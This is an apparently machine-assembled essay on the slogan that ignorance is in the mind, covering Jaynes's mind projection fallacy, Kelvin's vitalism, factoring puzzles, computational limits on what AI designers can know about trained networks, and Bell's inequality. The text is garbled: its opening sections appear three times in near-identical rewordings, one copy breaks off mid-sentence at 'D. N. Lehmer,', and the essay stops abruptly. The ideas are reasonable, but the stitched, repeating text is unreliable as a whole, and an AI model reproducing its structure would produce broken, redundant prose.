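# Ignorance in the mind and the limits of what AI designers can know

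## What does it mean to say that ignorance is in the mind and not in the world?

Philosophers of knowledge use "ignorance" to mean a relation between a mind and a fact it does not know. According to a well-known slogan, ignorance is in the mind and not in the world. The slogan grew out of a dispute about probability, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and the dangers of AI, brought it to readers who care about AI. It is compatible with a worry about AI designers that seems to contradict it. Designers have limited observations, computing power and time before they must decide whether to release a system, and some facts about the system may stay out of their reach whatever they do. Seeing why the slogan and the worry are compatible requires some care about what the slogan claims.

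### A coin under a hand

A short entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, uses a tossed coin hidden under your hand as its standard example. The puzzle is how heads can have a probability of 50% when the coin has already landed one way or the other. The answer is that the 50% describes your knowledge of the coin. Lifting your hand changes what you know but leaves the coin as it was.

In *Probability is in the Mind*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines an automatic coin-flipper and a robot with very sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics. The robot watches the machine prepare to flip the coin and can predict the result with 90% accuracy, while a person standing next to it can do no better than even odds. Each probability is correct given what that observer has seen, and Yudkowsky denies that there is also a "real probability" that either could be wrong about.

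His card example makes the same point without the robot. He draws two cards from a set of four, the aces and twos of hearts and spades. If he tells you only that he holds at least one ace, five hands remain possible and one of them is the pair of aces, so the probability of a pair is 1/5. If he tells you instead that he holds the ace of spades, three hands remain and the probability is 1/3, even though he may be holding the same cards in both cases.

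Not everyone uses the word "probability" this way. Suppose someone tells you only that a coin is biased, and you have to give the probability of heads. A frequentist defines that probability as the proportion of heads in an endless run of tosses, so he will accept any answer except 0.5, which would mean the coin was fair. A Bayesian says 0.5, because he uses probability to measure a state of information and nothing you know favours heads over tails. Yudkowsky sides with the Bayesian, but the disagreement hardly matters for the question of ignorance. The frequentist doesn't think the uncertainty is in the coin either, and only uses "probability" to describe a feature of the coin and the way people toss it.

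### The mind projection fallacy

The usual metaphor compares a mind's beliefs about the world to a map, and the world to the territory. A blank patch on the map means that the mapmaker has no information about that ground, not that the ground itself is blank.

E. T. Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, gave a name to the habit of confusing the two. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989) he called it the mind projection fallacy and compared it to a film projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip of film look like objects moving across a large screen. A year later, in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he distinguished two forms:

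- (A) my own imagination → a real property of nature
- (B) my own ignorance → nature is indeterminate

Jaynes's example of form (A) is the invention of gods who control the weather and the seas. He didn't object to imagination, and he thought that forming the right hypothesis was the highest kind of creativity, but he wanted scientists to treat what they imagine as a guess and be ready to discard it. Form (B) is subtler, because the person who commits it admits to not knowing something but then treats that ignorance as a property of nature. Jaynes made this criticism mainly of quantum theory, where his case is much more contested than it is for coins.

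He also thought that the fallacy kept physicists from real results. His example was sugar dissolved in water, which spreads from where there is more of it to where there is less. The water hits each sugar molecule equally from left and right, so the best guess about where the molecule will be a moment from now is where it is already. The laws of motion work the same way backwards in time, so one might argue that the best guess about where it was a moment ago is also where it is already. Its average velocity would then be zero, and so would the flow of sugar, which contradicts the fact that the sugar spreads.

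Jaynes found the error in the backward step. Someone who knows that the sugar was denser on the left can infer something about the past that is not in the laws of motion, which is that a molecule here now more probably came from the left, because more molecules were there. Adding that knowledge through Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new information, gives both the flow and Einstein's formula for the diffusion coefficient, D = (δx)²/2τ, where (δx)² is the expected square of the distance a molecule moves in a time τ. The forces on the molecule are the same in both calculations. Jaynes argued that a physicist who thinks the probability is a physical thing will feel that he has no right to change it merely because he knows more.

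Yudkowsky applied the term to much more than probability. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, also on Read the Sequences, he describes old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, when it depends just as much on who is looking. A creature with a different evolutionary history would probably not find her attractive.

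### Kelvin's muscles

Yudkowsky's best-known example concerns living bodies. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, another of the Read the Sequences essays, he quotes the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin on how an animal's will moves its limbs. Kelvin was defending a form of vitalism, the theory that living matter differs from dead matter by a special vital force, or *élan vital*. His view was a considered one. In *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*, he had worded his basic axiom of thermodynamics to cover only what "inanimate material agency" can do, which left the question of animals open.

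Yudkowsky's first complaint about the vital force is that it explains nothing. Someone who has just learned that *élan vital* moves the hand still cannot predict whether the moving hand will give off heat or absorb it. The theory gives the same answer whatever the hand does, so it rules nothing out. He compares it to the explanation given by a physician in Molière, that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency". His second complaint is that such answers make people stop asking why.

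The other complaint is about the essay's tone. Yudkowsky accuses the vitalists of taking pride in not knowing, and I suspect this tone has made the essay memorable.

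## What does it mean to say that ignorance is in the mind and not in the world?

Philosophers of knowledge use "ignorance" for a relation between a mind and a fact it does not know. A well-known slogan places ignorance in the mind and not in the world. It grew out of a dispute about probability, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and the dangers of AI, brought it to readers who care about AI. The slogan is compatible with the worry that some facts about an AI system may stay out of its designers' reach whatever they do, because they have limited observations, computing power and time before they must decide whether to release it. The two sound opposed, and seeing why they are compatible requires care about what the slogan claims.

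### A coin under a hand

The standard example in a short entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, is a tossed coin hidden under your hand. The coin has already landed heads or tails, so the 50% probability you give to heads describes your own uncertainty. Lifting your hand changes what you know but doesn't change the coin.

In *Probability is in the Mind*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a robot with very sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics watching an automatic coin-flipper get ready. The robot can predict how the coin will land with 90% accuracy, while a person standing next to it can do no better than 50%. Each probability is correct given what that observer has seen, and Yudkowsky denies that there is also a "real probability" that they could be wrong about.

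His card example makes the same point without the robot. He takes the ace and the two of hearts and the ace and the two of spades, and draws two of the four. If he tells you only that he holds at least one ace, five hands remain possible and one of them is the pair of aces, so the probability of a pair is 1/5. If he tells you that he holds the ace of spades, three hands remain and the probability is 1/3, even though he may be holding the same cards both times.

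Some people use the word "probability" differently. If you are told only that a coin is biased, a frequentist will say that the probability of heads could be anything except 0.5. He defines probability as the proportion of heads in an endless run of tosses, and for a biased coin that proportion isn't 0.5. A Bayesian, for whom a probability measures a state of information, says 0.5, because nothing you know favours heads over tails. Yudkowsky sides with the Bayesian. The disagreement hardly matters to the question of ignorance, because the frequentist doesn't think that the coin is unsure of anything either, and uses "probability" to describe a feature of the coin and the way people toss it.

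### The mind projection fallacy

The usual metaphor for this is a map and a territory. The map is a mind's beliefs about the world, and the territory is the world itself. A blank patch on the map means that the mapmaker has no information about that ground, not that the ground is blank.

E. T. Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, gave a name to the habit of confusing the two. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989) he called it the mind projection fallacy and compared it to a film projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip of film look like objects moving across a large screen. A year later, in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he distinguished two forms:

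- (A) my own imagination → a real property of nature
- (B) my own ignorance → nature is indeterminate

Jaynes's example of form (A) is the invention of gods who control the weather and the seas. He thought that conceiving the right hypothesis was the highest form of creativity, but he wanted scientists to treat what they imagine as a guess and be ready to discard it. Form (B) is subtler, because the person admits to not knowing something but then treats that ignorance as a property of nature. Jaynes directed this criticism chiefly at quantum theory, where his case is much more contested than it is for coins.

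He also thought that the fallacy had kept physicists from finding real results. One of his examples was sugar dissolved in water, which spreads from where there is more of it to where there is less. One argument wrongly concludes that the sugar doesn't flow. The water hits each sugar molecule equally from left and right, so the best guess about where a molecule will be a moment from now is where it is already. The laws of motion work the same way backwards in time, so one might argue that the best guess about where it was a moment ago is also where it is now. Its average velocity would then be zero, and so would the flow of sugar.

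Jaynes found the error in the backward step. Someone who knows that the sugar was denser on the left also knows that a molecule that is here now more probably came from the left, because more molecules were there. The laws of motion do not contain this information about the past. Including it through Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new information, gives both the flow and Einstein's formula for the diffusion coefficient, D = (δx)²/2τ, where (δx)² is the expected square of the distance a molecule moves in a time τ. The forces on the molecule are the same in both calculations. Jaynes argued that a physicist who thinks the probability is a physical thing will feel that he has no right to change it merely because he knows more.

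Yudkowsky extended the term beyond probability. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, also on Read the Sequences, he points to old magazine covers of an alien monster carrying off a girl in a torn dress. Attractiveness depends just as much on who is looking as on the woman, but the artist treated it as a property of hers, like height. An alien with a different evolutionary history probably wouldn't find her attractive.

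### Kelvin's muscles

Yudkowsky's main example of mistaking ignorance for a property of things is vitalism, the theory that a special vital force, or *élan vital*, separates living matter from dead matter. *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, from the same Read the Sequences collection, quotes the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin defending a form of vitalism in a passage on how an animal's will moves its limbs. Kelvin's physics had left room for this view. In *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*, he limited an axiom of thermodynamics to what "inanimate material agency" can do, which excluded animals.

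Yudkowsky argues that the vital force, or *élan vital*, explains nothing. Someone who learns that it moves the hand still cannot predict whether the moving hand will give off heat or absorb it. The explanation is the same whatever the hand does, so the theory rules nothing out. He compares it to the claim by Molière's physician that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency". Such an answer does little except stop the people who accept it from asking further.

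Yudkowsky also accuses the vitalists of mistaking their own bafflement for a discovery about life, but Kelvin's wording deserves a closer look than he gives it. Kelvin first places the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Without "infinitely", this is a fair report on the science of his day, when scientists knew nothing of what DNA does and little of the chemistry of muscle. He then calls the powers of living things "infinitely different from any possible result of the fortuitous concurrence of atoms". This is a claim about what atoms can ever do, and the state of science in his day gave him no grounds for it. The fallacy lies in moving from the first claim to the second. Wöhler had already synthesised urea, a product of the body, in 1828, when Kelvin was a child, and Yudkowsky counts this as a major blow to vitalism. The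 efficiency of muscles, which some thought might break the second law of thermodynamics, is one of the three mysteries that Jaynes set out to clear up in 1989.

If ignorance is in the mind and not in the world, then "we do not understand it" cannot serve as an explanation, even under an impressive name, or as a finding about the thing itself. People can still say that they do not understand something, and even that they do not expect to understand it in time.

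### Missing observation and missing computation

In the coin example, the person lacks an observation, and thinking about coins can't replace lifting the hand. A person can also remain ignorant after seeing everything relevant.

The mathematician Carl Pomerance met this kind of ignorance in a school contest around 1960. One problem, he recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance, 1996), was to factor 8051 within five minutes. Anyone who can read the number has all the information that fixes its factors, so he lacked only a computation. He had a sure method, which was to try divisors one after another up to the square root, about 90. But he guessed that the examiners had something cleverer in mind, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, began dividing too late and missed the problem. The cleverer method is to write 8051 as a difference of squares, 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7)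 = 83 × 97.

Some formal theories of knowledge cannot represent ignorance of mathematical facts. In the standard model, a mind knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with its information. The equation 83 × 97 = 8051 is true in every situation, so the model implies that everyone already knows it. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007) compares four ways of repairing the model, partly because people who study security need to reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large number.

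Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, challenges the model with simple cases. A person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, someone who quickly confirms that 43 × 37 = 1591 may be stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson proposes that knowing such things means having a method that answers a family of similar questions in reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplying and no known fast method for factoring large numbers. He does not claim that this settles the matter, since one question can belong to several families. For example, whether 432,150 is composite looks hard until you notice that it ends in 0. Still, a theory is wrong about Pomerance if it implies that he knew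 the answer all along.

The standard measures of information have a similar limitation, in that they ignore how long a computation takes. Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. For the factors of a number this length is tiny, however large the number, because one short program ("try every divisor") works for all of them. By that measure the factors contain almost no information beyond the number itself, but for a finite mind the whole difficulty is the program's running time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with a given computing budget can extract from data, so that the same data may look random to one observer and orderly to another.

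One of their cases sits on the border between the two kinds of ignorance. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits that no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can tell from true randomness. If the observer knows which generator made the string, a long enough stretch of it will usually fit only one seed, so he has the evidence to identify the seed but not the time to try them all. Telling him the seed would also end his ignorance, which makes it look as though he lacked an observation.

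Designers of modern AI systems are in much the same position. Most of these systems are trained networks. The designers write a fairly short piece of code that multiplies input numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this layer after layer to produce an output. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is useless at first. An automatic procedure then runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the output becomes useful. A large network may have many billions of weights. No person chose their values, and none is labeled with its purpose.

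The designers can nonetheless read every one of those numbers. They can also run the network on any input they like, which is comparable to multiplying 83 by 97. Asking whether there is any input at all that would make it produce something dangerous is more like asking for the factors of 8051: the weights fix the answer, and somebody still has to find it. (They lack observations too, of course. Nobody can read off from the weights what the users will type next year.)

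Finzi and colleagues give an example in which the gap appears even earlier. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2018, reached superhuman play using only the rules of each game and a training procedure, both simple to describe, with no human games to copy. Someone who knew the rules and the procedure but had not run the training would have had nearly everything that went into AlphaZero, and still would not have known how it played.

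### Four claims

People who say that ignorance is in the mind may mean any of four things:

- (1) Ignorance always belongs to some knower.
- (2) Nothing is mysterious in itself.
- (3) Every fact is knowable in principle, meaning that some possible mind could come to know it.
- (4) These designers can know this fact before they must decide.

Claim (1) is close to a definition, and it is hard to see how anyone could reject it. It rules out ignorance without someone who is ignorant, but ignorance can still depend partly on the world. Whether a shelf is out of reach depends on both the height of the shelf and the height of the person. Similarly, how easily someone can factor a number depends partly on the number. The difference of squares method quickly factors 8051 because its factors are close together, but Pomerance notes that only a small fraction of numbers have a divisor near their square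 root.

Yudkowsky explicitly asserts (1) and (2). In these essays he asserts neither (3) nor (4), and neither follows from (1) and (2). Suppose there is some fact that no possible mind could ever learn. Every mind is then ignorant of it, and each case of ignorance belongs to the mind that has it, so (1) holds. The fact itself is still an ordinary fact, so (2) holds as well. But (3) is false, so (1) and (2) together do not imply it. This argument does not establish whether such facts exist.

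A defender of the slogan might reply that "mysterious in itself" just means "unknowable to any possible mind". One can use the words that way, but then (2) makes the same claim as (3), and the examples of the coin and the map no longer support it. The remaining support is the historical record, which Yudkowsky relies on when he writes of people discovering, again and again, that a deeply mysterious question had an unmysterious answer. That record gives some reason for optimism, but it includes only solved problems, so a question that nobody can ever answer would not appear in it.

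The gap between (3) and (4) is easier to see, because (3) is about some possible mind with no deadline and (4) is about particular people who have one. Pomerance had a method that was certain to work (83 is only the 23rd prime, so 23 divisions would have been enough), but he ran out of time. Aaronson estimates that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take something like 10⁶⁰ computational steps. A machine that did 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 3 × 10³⁴ years. Whether White can force a win is therefore knowable in principle, but no one who must decide anything this century should count on getting the answer that way. Mathematicians have also confused the two claims. Pomerance recalls that in the middle of the twentieth century, most books largely ignored the factoring of big numbers because they considered it doable in principle and so saw nothing to discuss.

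People also err in the other direction and take their own lack of a method for a permanent barrier. In 1874 the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons printed the number 8616460799 and, as MathWorld's entry on *Jevons' Number* quotes him, thought it unlikely "that anyone but myself will ever know" its two factors. D. H. Lehmer's father, D. N. Lehmer,

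## What does it mean to say that ignorance is in the mind and not in the world?

Philosophers of knowledge use "ignorance" to mean a relation between a mind and a fact it does not know. According to a well-known slogan, ignorance is in the mind and not in the world. The slogan grew out of a dispute about probability, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and the dangers of AI, brought it to readers who care about AI. It is compatible with a worry about AI designers that seems to oppose it. Designers have limited observations, computing power and time before they must decide whether to release a system, and some facts about that system may stay out of their reach whatever they do. Seeing why the slogan and the worry are compatible takes some care about what the slogan claims.

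### A coin under a hand

A short entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, uses a tossed coin hidden under a hand as its standard case. The coin has already landed heads or tails, but you can still give heads a probability of 50% because the probability describes what you know about the coin. Lifting the hand changes your knowledge but doesn't change the coin.

In *Probability is in the Mind*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines an automatic coin-flipper and a robot with very sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics. The robot watches the machine prepare to flip the coin and can predict the result with 90% accuracy, while a person standing next to it can do no better than even odds. Each probability is correct given what that observer has seen, and Yudkowsky denies that there is also a "real probability" that they could both be wrong about.

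His card example makes the same point without the robot. He draws two cards from a set of four, the aces and twos of hearts and spades. If he tells you only that he holds at least one ace, five hands are possible and one is the pair of aces, so the probability of a pair is 1/5. If he tells you that he holds the ace of spades, three hands are possible and the probability is 1/3, even though he may be holding the same cards both times.

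Not everyone wants to use the word "probability" this way. Suppose someone tells you that a coin is biased, and nothing else. A frequentist, for whom a probability is the proportion of heads in an endless run of tosses, will accept any answer except 0.5, because a biased coin is one whose proportion differs from 0.5. A Bayesian, for whom a probability measures a state of information, says 0.5, because nothing you know favours heads over tails. Yudkowsky sides with the Bayesian. The disagreement hardly matters for the question of ignorance, because the frequentist uses "probability" to describe the coin and the way people toss it, and doesn't think the coin is uncertain either.

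### The mind projection fallacy

The usual metaphor for this is a map and a territory, where the map is a mind's beliefs about the world and the territory is the world itself. A blank patch on the map means that the mapmaker has no information about that ground, not that the ground is blank.

E. T. Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, gave a name to the habit of confusing the two. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989) he called it the mind projection fallacy and compared it to a film projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip of film look like objects moving across a large screen. A year later, in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he distinguished two forms:

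- (A) my own imagination → a real property of nature
- (B) my own ignorance → nature is indeterminate

Jaynes's example of form (A) is the invention of gods who control the weather and the seas. He didn't object to imagination, and he thought that conceiving the right hypothesis was the highest form of creativity, but he wanted scientists to treat what they imagine as a guess and be ready to discard it. Form (B) is subtler, because the person admits to not knowing something but then treats that ignorance as a property of nature. Jaynes made this charge chiefly against quantum theory, where his case is much more contested than it is for coins.

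He also thought that the fallacy had kept physicists from getting real results, for example in explaining why sugar dissolved in water spreads from where there is more of it to where there is less. The water hits a sugar molecule equally from left and right, so the best guess about where the molecule will be a moment from now is its current position. The laws of motion work the same way backwards in time, so one might argue that its current position is also the best guess about where it was a moment ago. Its average velocity would then be zero, and so would the flow of sugar, which is false.

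Jaynes found the error in the backward step. Someone who knows that the sugar was denser on the left can infer that a molecule here now is more likely to have come from the left, because more molecules were there. The laws of motion do not contain this information. Including it through Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new information, gives the flow and Einstein's formula for the diffusion coefficient, D = (δx)²/2τ, where (δx)² is the expected square of the distance a molecule moves in a time τ. The forces on the molecule are the same in both calculations. Jaynes argued that a physicist who thinks the probability is a physical thing will feel that he has no right to change it merely because he knows more.

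Yudkowsky applied the term well beyond probability. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, also on Read the Sequences, he points to old magazine covers on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated attractiveness as something the woman has, like height, but it depends just as much on who is looking, and an alien with a different evolutionary history would probably not be attracted to her.

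### Kelvin's muscles

Yudkowsky's main example of treating ignorance as a property of things concerns living bodies. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, from the same Read the Sequences collection, he quotes the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin on how an animal's will moves its limbs. Kelvin was defending a form of vitalism, the theory that a special vital force, or *élan vital*, separates living matter from dead matter. His physics had left room for this theory, since *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* limits an axiom of thermodynamics to what "inanimate material agency" can do, which excludes animals.

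Yudkowsky objects that the vital force explains nothing. Someone told that *élan vital* moves the hand still cannot predict whether the moving hand will give off heat or absorb it. *Élan vital* would be the explanation whatever the hand did, so the theory rules nothing out. He compares this to the explanation given by a physician in Molière, that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency". Accepting such an answer does little more than stop people from asking further questions.

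Yudkowsky also accuses the vitalists of mistaking their own bafflement for a discovery about life, though he could have examined Kelvin's wording more closely. Kelvin first places the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Apart from the word "infinitely", this fairly describes the science of his day, when nobody knew what DNA does and little was known about the chemistry of muscle. He then calls the powers of living things "infinitely different from any possible result of the fortuitous concurrence of atoms". This is a claim about what atoms can ever do, and the state of science gave him no grounds for it. The fallacy lies in moving from the first statement to the second. Yudkowsky counts Wöhler's synthesis of urea, a component of urine, as a major blow to vitalism because it showed that mere chemistry could duplicate a product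 of the body. In 1989, Jaynes set out to clear up three mysteries, one of which was whether the high efficiency of muscles breaks the second law of thermodynamics.

So the slogan rules out treating "we do not understand it" as an explanation, even under an impressive name, or as a finding about the thing itself. People can still say that they do not understand something, and even that they do not expect to understand it in time.

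### Missing observation and missing computation

In the coin example, the person lacks an observation, and no amount of thinking about coins can replace lifting the hand to look. A person can also remain ignorant after seeing everything relevant.

The mathematician Carl Pomerance met this kind of ignorance in a school contest around 1960. As Pomerance (1996) tells it in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, one problem was to factor the number 8051 within five minutes. The number itself determines its factors, so once he had read it, he lacked only a computation. He knew he could find them by trying divisors one after another up to the square root, about 90. But he guessed that the examiners had something cleverer in mind, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, began dividing too late and missed the problem. The clever way is to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7². This factors into (90 − 7)(90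 + 7), or 83 × 97.

Some formal theories of knowledge cannot represent ignorance of a mathematical fact. In the standard model, a mind knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with its information. The equation 83 × 97 = 8051 is true in every situation, so the model implies that everybody knows it. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007) compares four ways to repair the model, partly because people who study security need to reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large number.

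In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) challenges the model with simple examples. A person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. Borrowing from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, he adds that someone who quickly confirms that 43 × 37 = 1591 may struggle to find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. He proposes that knowing such things means having a method that answers a whole family of similar questions in reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplying but no known fast method for factoring large numbers. He does not claim that this settles the matter, since one question can belong to several families. For example, whether 432,150 is composite looks hard to determine until you notice that the number ends in 0. Still, a theory that implies Pomerance knew the answer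 all along misdescribes what happened to him.

Standard measures of information have a similar limitation. Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. If y is a number and x is its factors, this length is tiny however large the number, because the same short program, which tries every divisor, works for every number. By this measure, the factors add almost no information to the number. But the measure ignores the program's running time, which is what makes factoring hard for a finite mind. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore propose a measure of how much structure an observer can extract from data with a given amount of computation. Under this measure, the same data may look random to one observer and orderly to another.

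One of their cases is on the border between missing observation and missing computation. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits that no observer with a realistic amount of computation can tell from true randomness. If he knows which generator made the string, a long enough stretch of it will usually fit only one seed, so he has enough evidence to identify the seed but not enough time to try them all. The case also looks like one of missing observation because telling him the seed would remove his uncertainty.

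Designers of modern AI systems, most of which are trained networks, are in much the same position. The designers write a fairly short piece of code that multiplies input numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this layer after layer to produce an output. At the start the weights are more or less random and the output is useless. An automatic procedure then runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds the output becomes useful. No person chose the weights, of which a large network may have many billions, and none is labeled with its purpose.

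The designers can nonetheless read every one of those numbers. They can also run the network on any input they like, which is comparable to multiplying 83 by 97. Asking whether there is any input at all that would make it produce something dangerous is more like asking for the factors of 8051: the weights fix the answer, and somebody still has to find it. (They lack observations too, of course. Nobody can read off from the weights what the users will type next year.)

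Finzi and colleagues point to a case in which this gap exists even before training. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2018, reached superhuman play without copying human games. It learned from the rules of the game and a training procedure, both simple to describe. A person who knew the rules and the procedure but had not run the training would have had nearly everything that went into AlphaZero and still not have known how it played.

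### Four claims

People who say that ignorance is in the mind may mean any of four things:

- (1) Ignorance always belongs to some knower.
- (2) Nothing is mysterious in itself.
- (3) Every fact is knowable in principle, meaning that some possible mind could come to know it.
- (4) These designers can know this fact before they must decide.

Claim (1) is close to a definition, and it is hard to see how anyone could reject it. It rules out ignorance without someone who is ignorant, but it does not make ignorance a matter of the mind alone. Similarly, whether a shelf is out of reach depends on both the shelf and the person's height. The difference of squares factors 8051 quickly because its factors are close together, and Pomerance notes that only a small fraction of numbers have a divisor near their square root, which is a fact about numbers.

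Yudkowsky explicitly asserts (1) and (2), but in these essays he asserts neither (3) nor (4), and (3) does not follow from (1) and (2). Suppose there is some fact that no possible mind could ever learn. Every mind is then ignorant of it, and each case of ignorance belongs to the mind that has it, so (1) holds. The fact itself is ordinary, with nothing mysterious about it, so (2) holds as well. But (3) is false in this case, so (1) and (2) together do not imply it. This argument does not settle whether such facts exist.

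A defender of the slogan might use "mysterious in itself" to mean just "unknowable to any possible mind", but then (2) is the same claim as (3), and the coin and the map no longer support it. The only remaining support is the historical record, which Yudkowsky relies on when he writes that people have discovered, again and again, that a deeply mysterious question had an unmysterious answer. That record gives some reason for optimism, but it includes only solved problems, so it would leave out any question that nobody can ever answer.

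The gap between (3) and (4) is easier to see, because (3) is about some possible mind with no deadline and (4) is about particular people with one. Pomerance had a method that was certain to work (83 is the 23rd prime, so 23 divisions would have been enough), but he ran out of time. Aaronson estimates that perfect chess on an ordinary board would take about 10⁶⁰ computational steps. A machine that did 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 3 × 10³⁴ years. Whether White can force a win is knowable in principle, but no one who has to decide anything this century should count on getting the answer that way. Mathematicians have also treated the two claims as one. Pomerance recalls that most books in the mid-twentieth century largely ignored factoring big numbers, because it was doable in principle and so supposedly left nothing to discuss.

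People also make the opposite mistake and treat their own lack of a method as a permanent barrier. In 1874 the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons printed the number 8616460799 and thought it unlikely "that anyone but myself will ever know" which two numbers multiply to give it, as MathWorld's *Jevons' Number* quotes him. Lehmer published the two numbers, 89681 and 96079, in 1903. The method that factors 8051 also works here. If one starts from 92825², the first square above Jevons's number, the 56th try gives 92880² − 3199². The method goes back to Fermat, two centuries before Jevons, and OEIS's *Decimal expansion of Jevon's number* records Donald Knuth's remark that Fermat could have factored the number in under ten minutes on the back of an envelope.

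Claim (4) can also change from false to true while the fact stays the same. A *Scientific American* column of the late 1970s estimated that a certain 129-digit number would be safe from factoring for 40 quadrillion years, though Pomerance adds that other estimates at the time were more modest. By 1994 his algorithm, the quadratic sieve, had factored the number. This didn't help people who had to decide what to do about the number when the column appeared, but those who concluded then that its factors were beyond human knowledge were wrong.

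Two inferences about AI systems fail for the same reasons. The first is that because ignorance is only in the mind, the designers can work out what their network will do. This infers (4) from (1). The second is that because the designers cannot work it out, the network is mysterious by nature. This rejects (2) because (4) fails, which is the mistake Kelvin made about muscles.

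## Is some uncertainty part of the world itself?

Claim (1), that ignorance always belongs to some knower, is easy to accept for coins and factors, where the fact already holds and somebody has yet to find it. Quantum physics is a harder case. On a common interpretation, two atoms can be alike in every respect, yet one decays in the next minute and the other doesn't. Someone who knew everything about both atoms beforehand would still be uncertain whether each would decay, so one might say that this uncertainty is in the atoms.

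### Jaynes against Copenhagen

Quantum theory describes a physical system by a mathematical object called its state, written ψ. In general, physicists can calculate from ψ only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. Einstein thought that a better theory would supply what ψ leaves out. Niels Bohr, the main author of the Copenhagen interpretation, replied that nothing was missing. Jaynes argued in 1989 that the two men misunderstood each other because Einstein was talking about what exists and Bohr about what people can find out. On this reading, both could be right.

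Jaynes thought that Bohr's followers had confused them. A year later, he described their view as holding that whatever ψ leaves undetermined is unknown "not only to us, but also to Nature herself". This was his chief example of the second form of the mind projection fallacy. He added that "no experiment could possibly demonstrate that no cause exists". Physicists can at most report that they found no cause, and he complained that these physicists hadn't looked for one because, according to their theory, there was none to find.

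Jaynes used the Poisson distribution to show how little a failed search proves. If a detector clicks at an average rate λ, the probability of exactly n clicks in a time t is e^(−λt)(λt)ⁿ/n!. The usual derivation assumes that no click influences any other, and some authors have concluded from data that fit the formula that the clicks don't influence each other. Jaynes answered that one could write a hundred different computer programs that each use a complicated rule to set the time of every click from the times of earlier ones. The clicks from all of them could fit the formula and show no sign of correlation. An experimenter who didn't know the rule would have almost no chance of discovering it by collecting more data.

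This is correct, and the pseudorandom generators in the previous section are such programs. But the argument is about a single stream of data, and experimenters can learn more from two streams recorded far apart.

### Bell's inequality

In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed how. A source sends one particle of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob. Each picks an angle, measures the particle's spin along it, and gets either +1 or −1. For the pairs Bell considered, Alice and Bob always get opposite results when they pick the same angle. This alone is no stranger than finding a left glove in one parcel and concluding that the other holds the right one. The results are harder to explain when the angles differ.

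Suppose that the particles carry hidden causes which fix every result in advance, and that nothing Alice does can affect Bob's particle, or the reverse. Let Alice choose between 0° and 90°, and Bob between 45° and 135°. Each pair of particles then comes with four numbers, all +1 or −1. Call the results that Alice would get at her two angles x and x′, and the results that Bob would get at his y and y′. Now combine them:

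S = xy − xy′ + x′y + x′y′ = x(y − y′) + x′(y + y′)

If y and y′ are equal, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. If they differ, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. So S is 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. Physicists call this the CHSH inequality, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who derived it in 1969.

Quantum theory predicts that the product of the two results averages −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two settings. Three of the four combinations of settings are 45° apart and average about −0.71. The fourth, 0° with 135°, averages about +0.71 and is subtracted in S, so the total is −2√2, or about −2.83. The sign of the total depends only on how the results are labelled, so it is usually dropped when comparing the maximum of 2 that local hidden causes allow with the 2.83 or so that quantum theory predicts.

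The derivation needs two assumptions that are easy to miss. The first is that neither side influences the other, because Bob's y has to be the same number whichever angle Alice picks. The second is that the choice of angles has nothing to do with the hidden causes. Alice can measure each particle at only one angle, so experimenters estimate the four averages from different pairs, which would not be fair without this assumption.

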